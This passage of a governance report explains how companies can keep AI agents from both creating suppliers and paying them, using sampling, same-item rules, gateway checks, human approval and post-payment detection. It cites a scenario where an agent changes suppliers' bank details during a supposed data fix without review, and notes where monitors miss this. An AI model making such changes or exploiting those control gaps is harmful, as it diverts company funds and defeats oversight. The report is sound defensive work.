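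A buyer can check this with a small trial. The software vendor's staff would create a dummy agent with the right to maintain suppliers in one system and the right to release payments in another, using different account names and no email address. If the product reports the conflict only after somebody links the accounts by hand, the buyer knows how much manual linking remains. A second trial could give the payment right to the agent and the supplier maintenance right to an employee who can call the agent.

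### Cost and mitigating controls

The cross-system rules will probably take the most time at the start, judging by the development bank that spent about ten months on them. A company that already has such rules can add agents with less work. Suppose it has 30 agents with eight tools each. Mapping the tools at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours, and recording accounts, owners and callers at two hours per agent takes another 60. If each agent then changes once a month and each change takes an hour to review, repeating the test takes 360 hours a year. Retesting takes most of the time in this invented example, so the company would probably save the most time by limiting how often tools change, or by testing only the changes that affect an account, token or sensitive function.

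Splitting duties between agents also creates ongoing work, because the company has to maintain several sets of instructions and investigate cases that stall between agents. A small finance team might reasonably prefer one agent with a mitigating control, provided the control can keep up with the agent.

Take an agent that makes 20,000 payments a year, or 80 per working day. A monthly review would come after about 1,700 payments. Checking every payment daily at three minutes each would take four hours, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. A 5% sample takes 12 minutes, but its value depends on the kind of error. If the reviewer samples a fraction f at random and there are m wrong payments, the chance of picking at least one is roughly

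1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If the reviewer samples 5% of payments (f = 0.05), the chance of picking a single diverted payment is 5%, and the chance of picking at least one of 20 payments with the same mistake is 64%. Sampling is therefore more useful for catching an agent that repeatedly misreads one invoice format than a thief who needs only one large payment.

A better control is to check each change to a supplier's bank details, a rare event that puts many later payments at risk. If there are 250 changes a year, an employee can phone the supplier about each one, using a number from an older record, and make only about one call per working day. The employee must call before the next payment and read the supplier's letter instead of the agent's summary of it. The company can then check a sample of payments for wrong amounts.

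Automated monitoring can cover more transactions. Oracle advertises more than 300 ready-made algorithms that review actual transactions for fraud, errors and policy breaches. But if an agent writes a wrong account number into a supplier's record and then pays that account, a rule that compares the payment with the record will not flag the payment, because the two match. Automatic approval may add no protection either. In Bradshaw's scenario, the agent changes suppliers' bank details during a supposed data fix, and the finance system approves the changes without anyone reviewing them.

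A mitigating control is reasonable for a fast agent if a person can stop the loss in time, or if the possible loss is small and recoverable. Limiting the value of each transaction helps, as in SafePaaS's role for low-value receipts, but 80 payments a day at a $500 limit can still total $40,000, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. An agent that reads suppliers' emails, changes their bank details and pays them without a pause meets neither condition, and the company should remove or split the agent's rights.

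The company should also set a daily payment volume at which its acceptance of the conflict expires. If the agent goes from making 80 payments a day to 800 and the reviewer still checks four, the share checked falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of checking at least one of 20 repeated errors falls from 64% to about 10%.

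## Blocking conflicting actions when the agent acts

A company that lets an agent keep conflicting rights can use dynamic separation rather than wait for a review to find out how the agent used them. Software checks each action as the agent attempts it and refuses any that would complete a conflict.

### Same rights, different suppliers

*Extending the BFA Workflow Authorization Model* gives an example with payment vouchers. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the payment. The company lets any clerk do either job, but not both on the same voucher, so fraud still takes three people even though the clerks aren't split into two fixed groups. If Ann prepares voucher 1 and Ben prepares voucher 2, each can issue the payment for the other's voucher.

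Sandhu (1988) proposed a way to enforce this. Each item carries an expression that lists the permitted steps:

prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk

As people carry out the steps, the expression turns into a history:

prepare • Ann; approve • Carla; issue • clerk

If Ann now tries to issue the payment, the system finds Ann's name in the history and refuses.

For an agent that can both create suppliers and release payments, the equivalent rule is to block it from paying any supplier it created. Suppose the agent created Northgate Cleaning in March, an employee created Hill Paper two years ago, and both suppliers now send an invoice for $900. The rule blocks the agent from paying Northgate Cleaning but lets it pay Hill Paper.

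| Rule | Northgate Cleaning | Hill Paper |
|---|---|---|
| No agent may hold both rights | The agent cannot pay, because the company has removed its payment right | The agent cannot pay, for the same reason |
| No agent may use both rights on the same supplier | The system refuses, and someone else has to release the payment | The agent pays |

The same-item rule also works when an agent holds the two rights at different times, because the history still shows that the agent created Northgate. A test of the agent's current rights would miss this conflict.

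As worded, though, the rule would let the agent replace Hill Paper's bank account number and then pay the new account. It should cover changes to bank details as well as new suppliers. It also needs a way to lift the block, such as having another person confirm the details. Otherwise, the list of suppliers that the agent cannot pay will keep growing.

Same-item rules save the most work when the agent has taken the earlier step on only a few items. A company creates a supplier once and may pay it for years, so most payments go to suppliers that the agent didn't create. But an invoice is normally entered, approved and paid only once. If the agent enters all 20,000 of a company's invoices, a rule against paying invoices it entered blocks it from paying any of them, which has the same effect as removing its payment right.

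Three of the six conflicts in the four-connector example involve creating a supplier, and same-item rules suit those well. The other three are between entering, approving and paying an invoice, so the rules would let the agent take only one of these steps on any invoice.

### What the rule needs

The supplier rule can be written as

refuse pay(p, s) if H contains create(q, t), where q = p and t = s

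Here p is the party asking to pay supplier s, and H is the history of earlier actions, in which party q created supplier t. The equals signs mean "the same party" and "the same supplier", even if the systems use different names for them. Northgate's history might look like this:

| Date | System | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Supplier portal | P7 | Creates supplier V-311 |
| March 4 | ERP system | INTERFACE | Copies the record in as supplier 100482 |
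| March 20 | ERP system | E3 | Asks to pay supplier 100482 |

P7 and E3 belong to the same agent, and both supplier numbers refer to Northgate. To refuse the payment, the software needs a history that includes the portal, an identity for the agent that every system recognises, and a way to tell that the two supplier records match. Without any one of these, the payment goes through:

| Missing element | What the check finds | Why it allows the payment |
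|---|---|---|
| Shared history | INTERFACE created supplier 100482 | E3 is a different account |
| Common agent identity | P7 created the supplier and E3 wants to pay it | P7 and E3 look like two parties |
| Matching supplier records | The agent created V-311 and wants to pay 100482 | V-311 and 100482 look like two suppliers |

A company can reverse the default and allow a payment only if the history shows that another party created or confirmed the supplier. Missing data then causes delays instead of bad payments. The company would first have to confirm its older suppliers, which may have been created before the history begins.

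The history has to last a long time. Sandhu distinguishes short-lived items, for which the system keeps a complete history, from long-lived ones. An invoice may be finished within a month, but a supplier record can last for decades. Companies usually keep SAP's log of opened transactions for two or three months, which is too short to cover a supplier that the agent created last year.

The history should not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for enforcing safety rules across groups of agents, keeps the records in the software that enforces the rules. That software can note a phone number when one agent looks it up and recognise it later in another agent's email. A company could track bank account numbers the same way and catch some payments even without matching supplier records. But an agent often sends only the supplier's number and leaves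 the ERP system to find the bank account. *OpenAgentFlow* also keeps these records only for a limited session, which is too short for purchasing.

If the agent has its own accounts, account linking, covered earlier, can supply the common identity. Under delegated access, the history may record only the users, so the rule can detect that one agent is working for both a clerk and a manager only if each entry also records the agent.

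Matching suppliers is difficult because names vary ("Northgate Cleaning Ltd", "Northgate Cleaning Limited") and several branches of one supplier may share a tax number. Bank account numbers are also unreliable for matching, because they are the detail most likely to differ when something has gone wrong. The simplest method is for the interface to store the portal's number, V-311, in the ERP record when it copies the supplier across. This doesn't help with suppliers that staff entered separately in each system.

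Master data software is meant to solve the wider problem by merging records that describe the same supplier or customer. In its guide to product news from May, SAP (2026) describes its Master Data Governance application as a single place to consolidate supplier data. SAP also planned to buy Reltio, whose software would help merge SAP records with records from other systems. The payment check would have to use the merged records, and the agent could pay a new supplier before its records were merged. If the software wrongly merged Northgate and Hill Paper, the check would refuse harmless payments to Hill Paper.

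### Checks in the application or in a gateway

If both actions take place in the ERP system, that system is the best place for the check. It records who created each supplier and processes every payment request, whether it comes from an agent, an interface or an employee. It can also check the contents of a payment run, where an agent may request payment of everything due on Friday without naming any suppliers and leave the ERP system to select the invoices. But the ERP system has no record of actions in the portal unless the company supplies one.

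A gateway is a program that passes an agent's calls on to its tools. If calls to the portal, the ERP system and the bank all go through one gateway, it can keep a history covering all three. However, according to *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026), systems typically authorise MCP tools by the caller's identity and the tool's name. An ordinary gateway check therefore establishes that the agent may use the payment tool, but does not consider which supplier it is paying.

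*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* adds a check of the call's contents. In its example, a user with valid permissions asks for a new issue in the task tracker Jira, and the software blocks the call because the text contains a Social Security number. A same-item rule also has to compare the contents with calls from weeks or months earlier. It cannot do this for the Friday payment run, because that call does not specify a supplier. It also misses actions the agent takes by another route, such as creating a supplier through a browser.

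SAP's design for Joule agents combines checks in the gateway and in the application. SAP calls the places where software can refuse a request "policy enforcement points":

| Enforcement point | What it checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the Agent Gateway | Whether the person or agent may call this agent | Available |
| Hand-off between agents | Whether one agent may pass work to another | Available |
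| Target application | The application's ordinary authorisations | Available |
| Between an agent and its tools | Whether the agent may use the interface or tool | Planned for the second half of 2026 |

As of early December 2026, SAP does not appear to have announced the release of the check between agents and tools. On October 27, SAP (2026) announced that outside agents could call Joule agents through the governed gateway, but this concerns calls from one agent to another. The same announcement used the future tense to describe the Enterprise AI Gateway, another product with policy enforcement. Three days later, Tredger quoted SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, as saying that the Business AI Platform was generally available with all its capabilities. Those might include the check, but Herzig did not mention it. A customer should test for it by having an agent call a tool that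 its policy forbids.

SAP has another product between agents and tools, the MCP Gateway in its Integration Suite. *ARC-1 behind SAP's MCP Gateway, a step toward the North Star architecture* (Zeis, 2026) reports a December test in which Zeis used a code editor to call ARC-1, an open-source MCP server for SAP developers, through the gateway. After Zeis read a piece of program code, SAP's workload statistics showed four matching requests, all under Zeis's own SAP user, so the gateway had preserved the user's identity.

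Zeis tried twelve tools over a read-only connection. Nine worked, one of them only after an extra step. ARC-1, the server behind the gateway, blocked the other three because they needed permission to read data or make changes. Zeis did most of the testing with AI on a free account, and the test did not involve payments or a history of earlier actions. SAP aims in the second quarter of 2027 to let customers put several outside MCP servers behind one gateway address, which could make it easier to collect a single history of actions across a supplier portal and an ERP system.

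The missing enforcement point may matter less for same-item rules than its position suggests, because SAP describes its purpose as ensuring that agents use only permitted interfaces and tools. The agent in the example has permission to create suppliers and to pay them, so it would pass the check both times. According to SAP, a company that connects to SAP through a third-party MCP server is responsible for that server's security, and it would probably have to build the same-item rule itself.

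### Approval by a person

An approval step can work with less data. If a person has to approve every payment an agent proposes, the software does not need to establish who created the supplier record.

Oracle's AI Agent Studio has an option to require a person's approval before Fusion commits requests that create, change or delete records. Oracle lists a Human Approval node and nodes that test conditions among the building blocks for workflow agents, which follow a fixed sequence of steps. A builder could presumably have the workflow look up who created the supplier and ask for approval only if the agent did. An approval should not let the agent do something that the running user cannot.

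Oracle's description requires a person to approve, but that person is not necessarily a second party. If a clerk asks the agent to create the vendor Northgate and later approves the payment to it, the clerk has controlled both steps. The company has to make sure that the approver is not the user who started either step, and it has to restrict who can edit the workflow, since a builder could otherwise remove the approval node. Another agent can give the approval only if it is independent of the payment agent, as with split agents.

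The approver should compare the supplier's details in the ERP system, not the agent's summary of them, with the supplier's letter. The system should block the payment if anyone changes the bank details after the approval, because the approver has not checked the new ones.

### A prototype that holds trades for a second person

In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a control of this kind for investment trades. Their agent answers a portfolio manager's questions about a fund's carbon emissions and can submit trades. An illustrative mandate limits the fund's carbon intensity, its exposure to high-intensity companies and the size of any single holding.

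A language model chooses each step, but conventional software carries it out and applies the controls. When the agent submits a trade, a separate service rechecks it against the mandate, which the service holds and the request cannot change. The holdings and emissions figures also come from other software, so the model cannot make a trade look compliant by supplying wrong figures.

The service clears a compliant trade at once. If a trade breaches the mandate and the user asks for an override, the service holds it until someone approves. That person must have the right to approve overrides and must not be the person who submitted the trade. The researchers tried three approvers on a trade that breached the mandate:

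| Approver | Right to approve overrides | Submitted the trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager | No | Not relevant | Refused |
| Submitter with the override right | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Compliance officer | Yes | No | Approved |

The submitter with the override right is the important case for segregation of duties. Like the clerk with the invented cleaning company, this user held two conflicting rights, and the service blocked the approval only because the user had submitted the trade. A check of access rights alone would have either flagged the user's access as a conflict or allowed the approval.

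Yu and colleagues also ran seven questions three times each, because the model's choices vary. The trade within the mandate cleared, and the trade that breached it stayed on hold. The model took slightly different steps in some runs, but it did not decide whether a trade could clear.

The prototype avoided the problems that make Northgate difficult because one service received the trade, stored the submitter's identity and handled the approval, so it already had the history, the identity and the item. The researchers used one agent and did not connect an order system, so the service recorded cleared trades but nobody bought or sold anything. They built the prototype around their own architecture and acknowledge that the tests show its boundaries can be enforced, not that those boundaries are better than another design. They did not measure the effects on security, performance or cost. The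 result is good evidence that software can enforce a same-item rule within one service, but offers little evidence that it can do so when an agent creates a supplier in one system and pays it in another.

### Detection after the payment

Some conflicting actions will get past these checks, so a company also needs a way to find them afterwards. Oracle sells a tool for this, Advanced Financial Controls. Christie explains that its transaction models select completed transactions that match a defined risk and can also use Oracle's records of changes. A company could use a model to find payments released by an account that had created the supplier or changed its bank details. As with access models, the company can deploy the model as a control, which sends each match to a named investigator.

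The tool has less data on transactions than on access rights from systems outside Fusion. Fusion supplies both, but Oracle Cloud Infrastructure supplies only access data, and the import for applications such as Workday and Salesforce covers only role assignments. A company could therefore find that an agent has conflicting rights in Fusion and an outside portal, but the tool would have no portal transactions to show whether the agent used them. The company would have to bring in the list of new suppliers separately, with the account that created each one.

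Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers and central logging, so that an auditor can follow a transaction from start to final posting. If the invoice, the approval and the payment all carry the number T-520, the auditor can find all three even if they are in different systems. In their commission case, a shared deal number would have let someone compare each commission with the later costs.

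However, a transaction identifier does not connect a payment to the creation of the supplier, because these are different transactions. The agent might create Northgate under T-301 in March and pay its invoice under T-520 in May. To connect them, the auditor also needs a supplier number that both systems share. The trace identifier in Yu and colleagues' prototype has a similar limit, since it follows the steps of a single request.

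SAP says its newer Ariba purchasing software links purchase requests, orders and deliveries. SAP planned to add traces of its agents' tool calls in the third quarter of 2026, along with software that compares an agent's steps with the expected process. These records could help block conflicting actions by showing which steps an agent took, but someone would still have to define which combinations of steps are forbidden for the same supplier.

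Detection may come too late to recover the money. If the agent releases a payment on Monday morning and the bank sends it that afternoon, an investigator relying on an overnight monitoring job doesn't receive the incident until Tuesday. The company can avoid this by running the test after the ERP system selects the payments but before it sends them to the bank. Acciarri and Sullivan advise companies to move from periodic testing to continuous monitoring, which shortens the delay but produces alerts that somebody has to investigate promptly.

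### Delay and approval workload

The number of approvals depends mostly on what triggers them. Suppose a company makes 20,000 payments a year, ten to each of 2,000 suppliers. Over the year, its agent creates the records for 100 of these suppliers and changes the bank details of another 250. Approving a payment takes three minutes, and confirming a supplier's details takes ten minutes.

| What a person checks | Checks per year | Hours per year |
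|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Every payment to a supplier that the agent created or changed | Up to 3,500 | Up to 175 |
| Each of those suppliers once, before its next payment | 350 | About 58 |

Confirming each supplier once takes the least time, though invoice amounts still need the separate sample check described earlier. The confirmation should expire if the agent changes the supplier's details again. If nobody confirms the suppliers, the workload in the middle row grows each year. Another 350 suppliers would raise it to 7,000 payments, or 350 hours.

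Approvals also delay legitimate payments. If the approver clears the queue each morning, a payment the agent proposes at 10 a.m. waits almost a day, and an invoice due that afternoon is paid late. The agent can reduce this delay by asking for confirmation when it creates or changes the supplier record, which may be weeks before the first payment is due. The company also needs a deputy approver for holidays, and that deputy must not be the person who asked the agent to create the supplier.
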